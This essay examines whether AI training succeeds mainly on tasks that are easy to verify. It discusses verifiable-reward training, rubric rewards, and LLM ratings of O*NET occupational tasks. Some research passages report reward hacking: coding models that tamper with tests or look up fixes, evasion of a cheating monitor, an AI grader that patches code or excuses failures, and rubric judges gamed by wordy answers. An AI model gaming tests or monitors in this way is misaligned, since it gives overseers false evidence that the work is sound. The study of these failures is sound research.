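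Most of AlphaFold's later predictions can't be compared with a structure determined by experiment. DeepMind and its partners have published more than 200 million predicted structures, roughly a thousand times as many as experimenters had determined. AlphaFold attaches a confidence estimate to each part of a prediction, and researchers know from proteins with known shapes that the estimate is informative. But the estimate comes from the same system as the prediction, so a biologist who needs to be sure about an unusual protein still has to do the experiment. A single prediction can therefore be hard to check even though the method as a whole is easy to check.

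### What comes before and after the check

AlphaFold may be famous because its task was easy to check. Suppose a science has a thousand open problems and only fifty can be scored easily and reliably. Developers who need a score to train their systems will work on those fifty. If they solve twenty, every success that people talk about will be checkable, even though 95% of the problems are not. A list of successes therefore shows that valuable narrow tasks exist, but not how common they are.

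Christiano's appeal to experience has a similar weakness. He agrees with Yudkowsky that researchers in other fields often choose problems because they look tractable, while people chose to work on AI alignment because it is important. If researchers also tend to avoid problems whose solutions they could not recognise, the history of research will make checking look easier than it would be for problems chosen for other reasons.

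The other part of the objection is that the narrow task is only the middle of the work. Biologists first spent decades establishing that a protein's shape follows largely from its sequence, collecting structures, and agreeing on a fair contest. Once researchers have the shape, they must still decide whether the protein is worth targeting, design a drug that affects it, and find out whether the drug helps patients. Those later steps are like the work in the migraine programme. Aguirre believes that for nearly any discrete, well-defined task, developers can probably construct a score and train a narrow system to outperform people. But much of the broad, hard-to-check work may go into making the task discrete and well defined.

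Drexler concedes much of this. He expects that defining tasks, and the range of solutions a system should search, will depend on human insight for some time. He answers that even fairly narrow automation speeds up the testing of human ideas, and that finding out what people want is part of a design task, not an obstacle to it. He also denies that a task needs a formal definition before a system can do it well, since nobody has formally defined a good translation. He is right, but without a formal definition, a person who knows both languages has to judge the translation, or a program has to compare it with translations that such people wrote. Neither check is as reliable as Lean.

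Drexler's answer also leaves the slowest steps to people. By the limit Gwern applied to trading, if people spend a fifth of a research project's time choosing problems and using results, the project can become at most five times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly. That would still be an enormous gain for medicine, but far less than enthusiasts for fully autonomous research hope for.

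Aguirre accepts that loss openly. In his account, scientists pose the questions and AI systems help answer them, so cures for many diseases will take longer, which he calls "a real cost". He thinks the delay is worth accepting because a catastrophe would be permanent, whereas a civilisation that waits can still build more powerful systems once it knows how to make them safe, and almost everyone will still benefit. The exceptions are mostly people who die of a curable disease in the meantime.

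## Whether mathematics and coding lead because of the tasks or the training

Aguirre believes that developers can construct a score for nearly any well-defined task, yet the training method behind many recent gains in AI has worked best in mathematics and programming. Tasks in these fields may be inherently easier to check than those in medicine or business. Another possible explanation is that mathematicians and programmers had already built good checks for their own use, and AI developers focused on the fields that had them. If the second explanation is right, other fields could catch up as people build checks for them.

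### How a model learns from a check

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program scores a model's attempts at a task, and the scores determine how the model changes. Suppose a developer wants a language model to get better at algebra and has thousands of problems with known answers. The model writes 16 solutions to one problem, and they differ because it picks each word partly at random. A program compares each solution's final answer with the known one and scores it 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The training software then adjusts the model to make successful solutions more likely and failed ones less likely, and moves on to the next problem.

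In a common version called GRPO, the size of the adjustment depends on how a solution compares with the others in its group. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

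Nobody has to show the model a correct solution, so it can find methods that its developers don't know. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink point out that its ability need not stop at the level of the best human workers. But the method requires many checks. Training on 10,000 problems ten times, with 16 attempts at each problem every time, requires 1.6 million checks. A computer can check that many short answers in minutes, but a specialist who spent ten minutes on each would need about 150 working years.

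The DeepSeek-R1 model popularized this kind of training for mathematics and programming in 2025, and researchers have since extended it to less routine mathematics. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model that learned to find counterexamples, with a separate program for each theorem to check them. The model's score rose in every branch of mathematics tested. In real analysis, the theory behind calculus, it doubled from 0.23 to 0.46, although that branch supplied only 6.7% of the training problems.

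### Wei's law and its five conditions

Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it, which he calls *verifier's law*. He also predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five conditions, which apply very differently to a bug with a failing test and to one of his own examples, the claim that a new diet is healthy.

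| Condition | A bug with a failing test | A new diet |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes, if they accept the test | Only roughly, since people value weight, energy and long life differently |
| A check takes seconds | Yes | No, it takes years |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes, on many computers | Only with a separate group of volunteers for each diet |
| The check closely tracks quality | Mostly, apart from cases the test misses | Weakly, because other habits and chance affect health |
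| Solutions can be ranked | One test only passes or fails, but many tests give a scale | Yes, by weight or blood pressure |

None of the conditions is about how long a task takes or how many skills it needs. For example, anyone can propose a diet in one sentence, but the task still fails most of the conditions.

As evidence for the law, Wei says that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI systems have so far solved them. But he also says that a benchmark would struggle to become popular without meeting the first four conditions, so there are hardly any uncheckable tasks to compare them with. The law is plausible mainly because, in training, a model can learn more from a million accurate scores than from a hundred doubtful ones.

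### How an early lead could grow

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper issued in June, gives an economic reason why a small advantage in one field might become a large one. In its model, AI systems get better at a task as data about it accumulates, and doing the task generates that data. Better systems make the task cheaper, so the economy does more of it, which produces more data.

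They write the productivity of machines at a task as *f* × *D*^η, where *D* is the data gathered so far and η is a number between 0 and 1, so each extra piece of data helps less than the one before. The factor *f* differs between tasks and measures how much the machines gain from a given amount of work. Checkability could affect *f*, because a task that is easy to verify may yield usable data faster.

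Suppose *f* is twice as large for auditing invoices as for negotiating contracts, η is 0.5, and data from one task doesn't help with the other. The long-run gap then depends on σ, which measures how readily the economy replaces one task's output with another's. Machines end up four times as productive at invoices as at contracts if σ is 1, and sixteen times as productive if σ is 1.5. If σ is above 2, the gap keeps growing, and machines may never take over some of the tasks.

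The result changes if data from one task also helps with others. Farboodi and colleagues prove that machines eventually take over every task if chains of these spillovers link each task to every other. The checkable tasks would still be automated first, and the others could lag for a long time if the links were weak.

This is a theory of how a lead could grow, and the researchers don't test whether checkability caused the lead that mathematics and coding have. They offer checkability as one of several interpretations of *f*. Another is how often a long procedure gives any signal of success. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink go further in summarising the paper as arguing that verifiability and frequent reward signals are the main factors. The model also treats *f* as fixed, but in practice people can make a task easier to check.

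### Checks that people built

For most of the history of mathematics, a proof was an argument that other mathematicians had to read and believe. Computers can check proofs today because people spent decades writing programs like Lean and translating known mathematics into a language that those programs accept. Programmers also wrote tests to protect their own products long before anyone used the tests to train a model. On this view, mathematics and coding differ from other fields mostly because people had already built the checks.

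Developers inherited much of the material for coding training tasks from programmers. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, which builds language models for the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a pipeline that collects software repairs from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Many of these repairs came with a new test. The pipeline separates the test from the repair, restores the faulty version of the software, and keeps the task only if the test fails before the repair and passes after it. Programmers had done the skilled work for other reasons, much as experimenters had for AlphaFold.

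Wei similarly says that people can make a task easier to verify by doing some work in advance. A competition problem becomes trivial to mark once someone has written the answer key. Preparing a key or a set of tests may take a lot of work, but the developer does it only once and can then use the result millions of times. A check can be worth preparing even for a single problem. Google's AlphaEvolve, which improves computer programs by repeated guessing and checking, uses such checks on problems like finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of a given size. It only has to solve the problem it is given, so the check doesn't need to be useful for any other.

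Researchers are still building checks for mathematics and coding, the two leading fields. If a system could translate ordinary proofs into Lean, a large part of existing mathematics could be used for training. Lean would reject most errors in translating the argument, but someone would still have to check that the theorem itself was translated correctly. In programming, *Multi-step SWE* (2026) gives an agent a series of changes to make to the same software and checks each one separately. When the task is to make the software faster, the agent scores 1 only if the output is still correct and the speed-up is greater than that of a reference solution.

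Investment in training is also starting to reach fields other than mathematics and coding. Farboodi and colleagues mention new firms that hire lawyers, doctors, bankers and journalists to label training data, and others that build virtual offices with an inbox, a chat program and a browser, where an AI system can practise a whole job. If this investment succeeds, the link between how easily a field's work can be checked and how well AI does it will weaken, because fewer fields will lack checks. If it fails despite heavy spending, that will be evidence that mathematics and coding lead because of the tasks.

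### Rubrics in medicine, law and writing

The main attempt to build checks outside mathematics and coding uses a *rubric*, a written list of criteria for a good answer. A second model judges which criteria each answer meets, and the result becomes the training score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the data company Scale AI, tried this with 7 to 20 criteria for each question.

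For a patient who writes in about chest pain, an essential criterion, with a weight of 1.0, might be that the answer tells the patient to call an ambulance. An important criterion (0.7) might be that it asks how long the pain has lasted, an optional one (0.3) that it explains possible causes, and a pitfall (0.9) that it avoids recommending painkillers and rest. An answer that meets all of these except the question about duration scores 2.2 out of 2.9, or 0.76. Grading a mathematics problem with a known answer is the special case in which the rubric has one criterion.

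Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model using a judge that marked its answers against rubrics. They tested it on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a collection with rubrics written by physicians, and it earned 35.9% of the available marks. The model earned 23.9% when the judge instead marked each training answer out of ten without guidance, and 31.7% when that judge also saw a reference answer. Most of the improvement over the unguided judge thus came with the reference answer, and the rubric added about four points. Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers worked about as well as rubrics written by people, but rubrics written without reference answers were worse. The training still drew on expert knowledge, though experts did not have to mark millions of attempts.

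In law, *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) compares two ways of training a small model on court cases. The first rewarded the model only for getting the court's final order right, and raised its average score from 4.02 to 4.31. The second used a rubric that broke each case into a tree of legal issues, and raised the score to 4.77, close to the 4.82 of a model nearly seven times as large. Training with the rubric took more than twice as long. *LexReward* (2026) applies the same idea to several kinds of legal work by turning a general account of legal quality into criteria.

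Training has improved even creative writing. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), people preferred the trained model's writing to the original model's 70.5% of the time. *RARE* (2026) uses video scripts to compare a rubric that changes during training with one that stays the same. Five doctoral students in computer science judged 60 pairs of scripts. The majority favoured the script produced with the changing rubric in 38 pairs and the one produced with the fixed rubric in 13, with no clear winner in nine. The test was small and the judges were not professional writers, but the result suggests that a rubric is less useful if it isn't revised during training.

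In a later Scale AI study, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), again including Gunjal, trained a model with one judge and then had three stronger judges from different companies check the points that judge had awarded. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge in medicine, all three rejected 39% of the newly awarded points early in training and 65% by the end. Often the criterion required two things and the answer contained only one. Gunjal and colleagues had used GPT-4o-mini both to train their models and to score them, so part of their reported gain may come from such errors. Some of it is probably real, because Mahmoud and colleagues' model also improved on HealthBench for the first 200 training steps, before losing a quarter of that improvement.

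With a better training judge, the stronger judges rejected only 15% to 21% of new points in medicine, but which model they preferred still depended on whether they used the rubrics. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical questions when they used the rubrics, and the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. Training had made the answers more complete but also much wordier and less accurate. About 90% of the marks in the rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, since it is easy to list what a good answer should contain and almost impossible to list every way it might mislead a patient. The stronger judges are models, so their opinion is not a doctor's. Still, their reversal shows that a rubric can be easy to apply without being a reliable check.

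### Whether training on mathematics helps elsewhere

Medicine and law may not need checks of their own if practising mathematics also makes a model better at other work, a spillover of the kind in Farboodi and colleagues' model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tests this by training models in one of four fields and calculating their guaranteed minimum accuracy in the other three. This minimum was higher than the original model's in nine of the twelve combinations. Training in mathematics raised it in all three other fields, by as much as 25.9 points for general reasoning. Training in writing database queries, however, lowered it by 4 points for mathematics.

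Other experiments also find that skills carry over. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a small model that practised games remained poor at them but improved by 21.8% at algebra. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that a model trained to use tools on mathematics problems showed similar changes in physics, biology, business and philosophy. The training method also seems to matter. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* found that skills carried over to other mathematics tests after reinforcement learning, but not after the earlier stage of imitating examples. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) describes a similar contrast in earlier work on mathematics.

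The pattern of transfer gives some support to the view that mathematics and coding had a head start. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that mathematics, coding and science gained from training in other fields, while logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables gained little. The paper suggests that models have already been trained on a lot of mathematics, code and science before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning brings out knowledge they already have. Checkability can't explain the difference, because logic puzzles are as easy to check as algebra. The supply of text can't explain everything either, because scores on the hardest mathematics and coding tests improved much less than scores on the easy ones.

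These experiments mostly measure transfer from one checkable task to another. A philosophy question with a known answer is still easy to mark, and answering it correctly is weak evidence that a model could write a good philosophy paper. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* cites DeepSeek-R1 as a more encouraging case, because that model was very good at creative writing after training mainly on reasoning. But the rest of its training may have made the difference. Measuring transfer to uncheckable work also requires a trustworthy way to judge that work, which the field lacks.

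### Why a reward wears out

Even in coding, a check may not last. *The Verification Horizon* claims that, with capable coding agents, producing a sophisticated program has become easier than reliably verifying it. This contradicts Christiano's view that verifying work is much easier than producing it in nearly every field. The Qwen Team tried four kinds of reward, each on a different kind of coding task, so the results don't show which kind works best.

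| Source of the reward | Coding task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, plus a monitor that looks for cheating | Repairing existing software | Passes without detected cheating rose from 40% to 61% |
| A judge that watches the page being used in a browser | Building web pages | Score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84 |
| Users' replies | Everyday work by the company's engineers | Score on an internal benchmark rose from 15% to 28% |
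| An AI agent that inspects and tests the code | Writing a whole program from a description | The agent picked the best of up to four programs 67% of the time |

Tests check only the final code, so a model can pass by finding the original fix online or tampering with the test. The Qwen Team added a monitor that checked the record of each attempt and reduced the reward for such shortcuts. A model trained without the monitor passed the tests on about 69% of attempts, averaged over three sets of tasks, but the monitor flagged 29 of those 69 percentage points as cheating. A model trained with it passed on only 61%, almost all of them apparently honest. The pass rate alone would suggest that the monitor made the model worse. The real rate of cheating may be higher in both cases, because the same monitor was used to shape the training and detect the cheating, and a model can learn tricks that the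 monitor doesn't recognise.

The other rewards also had weaknesses. An earlier judge for web pages, which looked only at code and screenshots, gave higher scores to longer code, so the model learned to write more code. Users are the best authority on what they want, but only 3.5% of their replies after the first request were positive, since satisfied users usually just ask for the next thing. The AI agent sometimes fixed a program's faults before grading it, or made excuses for failed tests.

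The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve, and that developers must keep improving the checks too. The experiments support this for software, where a stronger model can find loopholes that a weaker one missed. They are weaker support for a general law, because the main comparison is between a monitor the researchers kept updating and no monitor, which doesn't show how quickly an unchanging monitor would have failed. Proofs may also be an exception, because even a stronger model has to prove a correctly stated theorem to get past Lean.

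The history of mathematics and coding therefore explains only part of their lead. People built the checks in both mathematics and medicine, but a proof checker tests exactly what mathematicians want, whereas a medical rubric is a proxy for a patient's health and becomes less reliable as a model learns to satisfy it. Investment can narrow the gap between the fields, but someone will have to keep paying to maintain the medical checks. Coding falls between mathematics and medicine because its tests are precise but don't check anything beyond the cases they cover.

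### Why the lead says little about length or breadth

Length can obstruct training even when checking is perfect, so a task that AI systems have not mastered may be long without being hard to check. *Can RL Teach Long-Horizon Reasoning to LLMs?* (2026) uses artificial logic problems whose answers a computer can check, however many steps the reasoning takes. The computation needed for training grew as a power of the number of steps, with an exponent of 1.04 for problems with only "if–then" rules and 2.60 for problems that also used "and", "or", "not" and "for all". Doubling the number of steps therefore roughly doubled the computation for the simplest problems and multiplied it by about six for the richest.

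In real work, long tasks are often also hard to check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, says that training on long tasks tends to stall or collapse when rewards are rare and hard to verify. A developer can't tell from such a failure alone whether the task's length or the poor check caused it. Short, narrow tasks, such as designing a logo, can also be hard to check, so that difficulty doesn't show that a task is long or broad.

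Models' stronger performance in mathematics and coding is good evidence that checks help training. But developers would have started with checkable tasks even if checkability had nothing to do with length or breadth, so we can't tell from their successes whether uncheckable tasks are usually long or broad. Finding out requires rating ordinary tasks on each property separately, including tasks that nobody has tried to train a model on.

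## What ratings of ordinary work show

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have come closest to rating ordinary work on these properties. They used the O\*NET database, which describes 894 American occupations, and no one left out tasks for being hard to score, so the ratings avoid the range restriction that affects benchmarks. But language models did the rating, so the results are useful only if a model can judge each property separately.

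### How a model rated each task

For each of 17,951 tasks, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink sent a model the task description, the occupation's title and a long set of instructions. The model first classified the task by whether it needs a body. In the 2026 revision, which uses Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as its main rater, 43.9% of tasks needed a body and received no further scores. For each of the others, the model named the task's main product and the likely obstacle to training. It then gave the task eight scores from 1 to 10, each with a short justification. A higher score always means that it is easier to train an AI system on the task. This produced complete scores for 10,045 digital tasks.

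Three of the eight scores correspond roughly to verifiability, breadth and required autonomy.

| Score | A task that scores 1 | A task that scores 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Only rare experts can judge it, and they disagree | A program can check it with certainty |
| Narrowness | Every instance is unique | Every instance has the same structure |
| Shallowness | It takes dozens of decisions, each depending on earlier ones | It has one input and one output |

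The verification score partly depends on whether a task can be checked automatically, including by tools that developers might build within five years. A task that a colleague could check at a glance may therefore get only a moderate score if no program can check it.

Shallowness is only a proxy for low autonomy. In the revised study, for example, nuclear reactor operators are among the occupations with high overall scores. Operators get immediate feedback from their instruments and may rarely need to make a long chain of decisions, but a single wrong decision can be disastrous. None of the eight scores measures how long a task takes.

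### How closely the scores go together

The three scores are strongly and positively correlated across digital tasks. The last column of the table shows each correlation as a share, calculated with the formula for a normal distribution from the first section.

| Pair of scores | Correlation | Share of the easier half on one score that is also in the easier half on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and narrowness | 0.76 | 77% |
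| Verification and shallowness | 0.68 | 74% |
| Narrowness and shallowness | 0.78 | 78% |

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average of the eight scores that captures the most variation between tasks. That average captures 69% of the variation, compared with about an eighth if the scores were unrelated. The figure was 65% in an earlier version of the study, which used the older Gemini 2.5 Flash as the rater. For the three scores in the table alone, the correlations imply about 83%. On these ratings, digital tasks differ mainly in being easier or harder all round, as the clerk and the hospital director do.

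Verifiability is more closely correlated with narrowness and shallowness when it means getting prompt, specific feedback than when it means leaving a product that can be graded. The feedback score correlates at 0.80 with both, while the gradable-product score correlates at 0.51 with narrowness and 0.57 with shallowness.

Tool access is the exception among the eight scores. It measures whether someone can do the task through text commands or programming interfaces instead of clicking around a screen. It correlates at 0.03 with verification, −0.03 with narrowness and 0.15 with shallowness.

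### Whether one impression shaped every score

The correlations might partly reflect how the model judges tasks. When people rate something on several qualities, their overall opinion tends to influence every rating, which makes the ratings correlate even if the qualities are unrelated. For example, a teacher who thinks a pupil is clever may also mark the pupil's handwriting generously. Psychologists call this the halo effect, a term that *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces to work by Edward Thorndike in 1920.

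The study's design leaves room for such an effect. The model gives all eight scores in a single response, after naming the main obstacle, and is told that they all measure suitability for the same kind of training. It must also consider the complexity, stakes, expertise and autonomy that the occupation implies. For example, "draft written correspondence" should score higher for a legal secretary than for a chief executive. This is sensible because the two write different letters, but a senior job title could also lower all three scores for a routine letter.

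Language models respond to prestige. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), researchers asked a language model to assess business models and sometimes added that a famous investor or entrepreneur backed the business. This shifted the assessments by 12 to 13 percentage points, although it gave no information about the business itself.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, directly measured the halo effect in models that marked Brazilian school essays on five criteria. Sunkavalli removed the effects of essay quality and marker strictness, then measured how strongly what remained of the five marks correlated. When six cheaper models marked all the criteria in one request, the median correlation was 0.31. It fell to 0.16 when each criterion had a separate request, and five of the six models improved. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate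 requests in its main tests to reduce the halo effect.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink used one request per task, so some of the correlation between their scores probably comes from that choice. Sunkavalli's figures can't show how much, because they leave out real differences in quality, while the correlations between task scores include real differences between tasks. Replacing the models with people might not solve the problem, because Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the models had a stronger halo effect than trained human markers.

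It is also hard to distinguish a halo effect from a real relationship. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) compared models' marks for language learners' writing with human marks for specific aspects such as logic. A model's overall mark sometimes matched the human marks for an aspect better than the model's own marks for that aspect did. The marks may reflect little more than a general impression, or learners who are good at one aspect may usually be good at the others. But models' ratings aren't always related. In *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025), a study of feedback given to students, several of the human reviewers' ratings rose and fell together, while most pairs of the model's ratings were almost unrelated.

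The tool access score is some evidence against a strong halo effect in the task ratings. The model gave it in the same response as the other scores, so an impression that raised every score equally would have made tool access correlate with them too. However, whether a program accepts text commands is a fairly concrete question, and a general impression can more easily influence answers to vague ones, such as how much expertise a task needs.

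### Whether other raters agree

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated the rating with two more models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3. The overall scores from these models and Gemini correlated at 0.87 to 0.90 across tasks and at about 0.97 across occupations. Each pair of models' classifications of tasks as physical or not also matched in about 94% or 95% of cases. The main results are therefore not specific to Gemini.

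This agreement doesn't rule out a halo effect, because the comparison uses the average of the eight scores. If a similar general impression of a task influenced every score from all three models, their averages would still agree. This is less likely because the models come from different companies. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that models from different families disagreed about twice as much as models from the same family when they graded the same material. But models that learned from much of the same text can make the same mistakes about an occupation.

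A better test would correlate one model's verification scores with another model's narrowness scores. This would prevent an impression from a single response from inflating the correlation, but a stereotype common to both models could still inflate it.

GPT-4 and people both rated tasks for the older index, which covers whether a language model could halve the time a task takes. It is the only index in the comparison with human ratings. Across 847 occupations, counting only digital tasks, the new index correlates at 0.38 with GPT-4's ratings but at −0.10 with the human ratings.

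The two indices measure different things, so the correlation between them could be near zero even if the new ratings were perfect. For example, a language model can help a chief executive draft a speech even if developers would struggle to train it to give better speeches. The drop from 0.38 to −0.10 is more troubling than the negative figure itself, because the question stayed the same and only the rater changed. Language models may agree with one another partly for reasons that people don't share.

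The human raters, rather than GPT-4, may sometimes have been wrong. They rated medical transcriptionists at 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-4 gave them 0.87, which seems closer to the truth for work that consists largely of turning speech into text. The correlation also varies greatly with small changes to the older index. It is 0.55 if the index counts only tasks that GPT-4 thought a language model could speed up by itself, and almost exactly zero if the index also counts, at full weight, tasks that need extra software. The human ratings therefore neither confirm nor refute the correlations between the three scores.

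### Asking workers and experts

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study, collected human judgements that are closer to required autonomy. It surveyed 1,500 workers about 844 computer-based tasks in 104 occupations, and 52 AI experts rated the same tasks. Both groups used the five-level *Human Agency Scale*. At H1, an AI system handles the task alone. At H3, the person and the system are equal partners, and at H5 the system can't work without continuous human involvement.

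Shao and colleagues report that occupations with more routine work and easily verifiable outcomes tend to need less human involvement. For example, experts rated most proofreading and computer programming tasks H1, but most tasks in managing information technology projects H4. The tasks they rated H5 stood out for needing specialist knowledge and communication with other people.

This fits the pattern in the language models' ratings and comes from people, but it is much weaker evidence about how strong the pattern is. The survey covered uncertainty and high-stakes decisions, specialist knowledge, communication and physical work, but not how easily someone could check the result or how many kinds of skill a task needs. A task can need deep knowledge of one subject without being broad.

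The scale also measures something different from required autonomy. A task can need human involvement because it involves many consequential decisions or because AI systems are bad at it. The experts placed mathematicians mostly at H5, along with aerospace engineers, although proving a stated theorem is the textbook example of work that is easy to check and needs little autonomy. This may be partly because mathematicians also choose problems and develop theories. It is also partly because the experts were judging the AI systems of early 2025. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) applies the same levels to 250,000 conversations, but there they measure a third thing, the autonomy that users granted.

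People also disagree a lot about such questions. Workers and experts chose the same level for only 26.9% of tasks, and for 47.5% the workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. The experts also disagreed with one another. Their ratings had an agreement score of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

Shao and colleagues asked workers a related question, how much they would like an AI system to take over each task, and the answers varied even more. After allowing for characteristics such as age, income and attitudes to AI, differences between tasks explained only 5% of the remaining variation, so about 76 workers would have to rate each task for the averages to be 80% reliable. People would probably agree more about how checkable a task is than about whether they want to hand it to AI, but replacing the language models with human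 raters would still be expensive.

### How large the narrow checkable class is

If the correlations are right and the scores follow a normal distribution, we can estimate how many digital tasks are checkable, narrow and shallow, meaning that they fall in the easier half on all three scores. If the scores were unrelated, 12.5% of digital tasks would be all three.

With correlated scores, the first step is to find the share of tasks that are in the easier half on two scores at once, which is 1/4 + arcsin(*r*)/2π. This gives 38.7% for checkable and narrow, 36.9% for checkable and shallow, and 39.2% for narrow and shallow. A normal distribution is symmetrical, so equal numbers of tasks are easy on all three scores and hard on all three. It follows that the share of tasks that are easy on all three is half of what remains after subtracting 50% from the sum of the three pairs. The result is about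 32%. In a single formula, it is

1/8 + [arcsin(0.76) + arcsin(0.68) + arcsin(0.78)]/4π ≈ 0.32.

| Class of digital tasks | With the rated correlations | If the scores were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable, narrow and shallow | 32% | 12.5% |
| Hard to check, broad and deep | 32% | 12.5% |
| Any mixture of easy and hard | 35% | 75% |

The narrow checkable class is therefore more than twice as large as it would be if the properties were unrelated. Digital tasks are about 56% of all tasks in the database, so the class makes up about 18% of the total. That figure excludes physical tasks, although many of them would otherwise qualify. Washing dishes, for example, is narrow, takes few decisions and is easy to check.

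The mixed classes shrink for the same reason. Tasks that are checkable but need a deep chain of decisions make up 13% of digital tasks instead of 25%. A long proof that security software lacks a certain kind of flaw would probably belong here. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) gives a similar example, inventing a new algorithm when a set of tests already exists. Tasks that are narrow but hard to check make up 11% instead of 25%. These include standard reports, which are routine to write but still need someone to read them.

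The correlation therefore benefits developers who want to use AI systems only on easy tasks. Those who want to use them on deep but checkable problems have fewer to choose from, though such problems still make up about a quarter of all checkable digital tasks.

A halo effect would reduce the contrast. If it accounted for half of each correlation, the narrow checkable class would be about 22% of digital tasks and the checkable but deep class about 19%. Replacing the verification score with the score for a gradable product gives 29% and 15%, respectively. The narrow checkable class would fall to 12.5% only if the properties were unrelated, in which case the rater's general impression or some other bias would have produced the whole pattern.

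The calculation is approximate because the scores are whole numbers and do not exactly follow a normal distribution. In the earlier version of the study, at least a quarter of digital tasks scored 3 for narrowness, so no cut-off could have divided them in half.

### What a stricter cut-off does

Half of all tasks score above the median for verifiability, even if most tasks are hard to check. In Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's earlier ratings, the median score for narrowness was 3 out of 10, and three-quarters of tasks scored 4 or less. A task that scored 4 would count as narrow in the calculation above, although its score is closer to the end of the scale where every instance is unique.

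To select tasks that are clearly easy to check, narrow and shallow, one can require each task to be in the best quarter or the best tenth on all three scores. The next table uses the same correlations.

| Cut-off on each score | Share of digital tasks | Share of all tasks | Share of digital tasks if the scores were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best half | 32% | 18% | 12.5% |
| Best quarter | 12% | 7% | 1.6% |
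| Best tenth | 3.4% | 1.9% | 0.1% |

The class shrinks quickly as the cut-off gets stricter, but the correlation between the scores has a larger proportional effect on its size. At the strictest cut-off, the class is about 34 times as large as it would be if the scores were unrelated.

These cut-offs are still relative. An absolute cut-off might require a score of at least 7 on all three. The earlier ratings averaged 4.5 for verification, 3.7 for narrowness and 4.4 for shallowness, with standard deviations of 1.9, 1.5 and 1.4. If those scores were normally distributed, about 3% of digital tasks would reach 7 for narrowness alone. Given the correlations from the revised study, fewer than 2% would reach 7 on all three.

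That estimate depends heavily on how high the rater tends to score. Between the two versions of the study, the average overall score of digital tasks rose from 45.5 to 52.0 out of 100, or about 0.6 of a point on the ten-point scale. If the narrowness scores rose by the same amount, about 7% of digital tasks would score at least 7, although the work had not changed. GLM-5.3 gave even higher overall scores, with an average of 59.6.

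Other studies have found the same problem. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models judge whether answers were correct. Switching models changed the leniency of the verdicts by up to 56 percentage points but rarely changed overall accuracy much. In Sunkavalli's study, two models that ranked essays about equally well could differ by more than 200 points out of 1,000 in their average marks. A model's ratings are therefore more reliable for comparing how easy tasks are to check than for estimating what share of tasks is easy to check.

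*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests a standard for verifiability that doesn't use rating scales. A task counts as verifiable if an expert can check the result soon enough, and for less than the most anyone would pay for the check. If an accountant can check a tax return for £20 and a mistake could cost the client thousands, the return counts as verifiable. A report that would take two days to check does not count if the client would pay for only an hour of checking. A task can therefore become verifiable because checking gets cheaper or because mistakes get more expensive. But O\*NET does not record what it costs to check each task, so nobody can apply the standard to its whole list of tasks without collecting new data.

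### Weighting tasks by pay

Every figure so far gives each task equal weight, whether it fills most of a payroll clerk's week or a few hours of an executive's year. To estimate how much money bounded AI systems could earn, it would be better to weight each task by the wages employers pay for it. If the tasks in the narrow checkable class took as long as other digital tasks but paid half as much per hour, they would account for 19% of digital pay instead of 32%. If they paid twice as much, they would account for 49%.

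Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have pay data only for whole occupations, drawn from about 94 million positions that Revelio Labs collected from public professional profiles. The half of occupations with the higher overall scores holds 78% of these positions and about 82% of the pay, estimated from each group's average salary. Weighting by pay therefore seems to favour trainable work, though much of the difference is between office work and manual work, which scores low because it is physical. Manual workers are also less likely to have an online professional profile, so the data probably underrepresent them.

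The pattern reverses among jobs where language models are already more useful than average. Occupations in this group with low overall scores pay about $123,000 a year on average, compared with about $99,000 for those with high scores. In the low-scoring occupations, 44% of positions are at manager level or above, compared with 20% in the others. This fits the idea that well-paid office work is broader and harder to check. However, the low-scoring occupations account for only about 7% of the group's positions and 8% of its pay, so weighting by pay makes little difference here.

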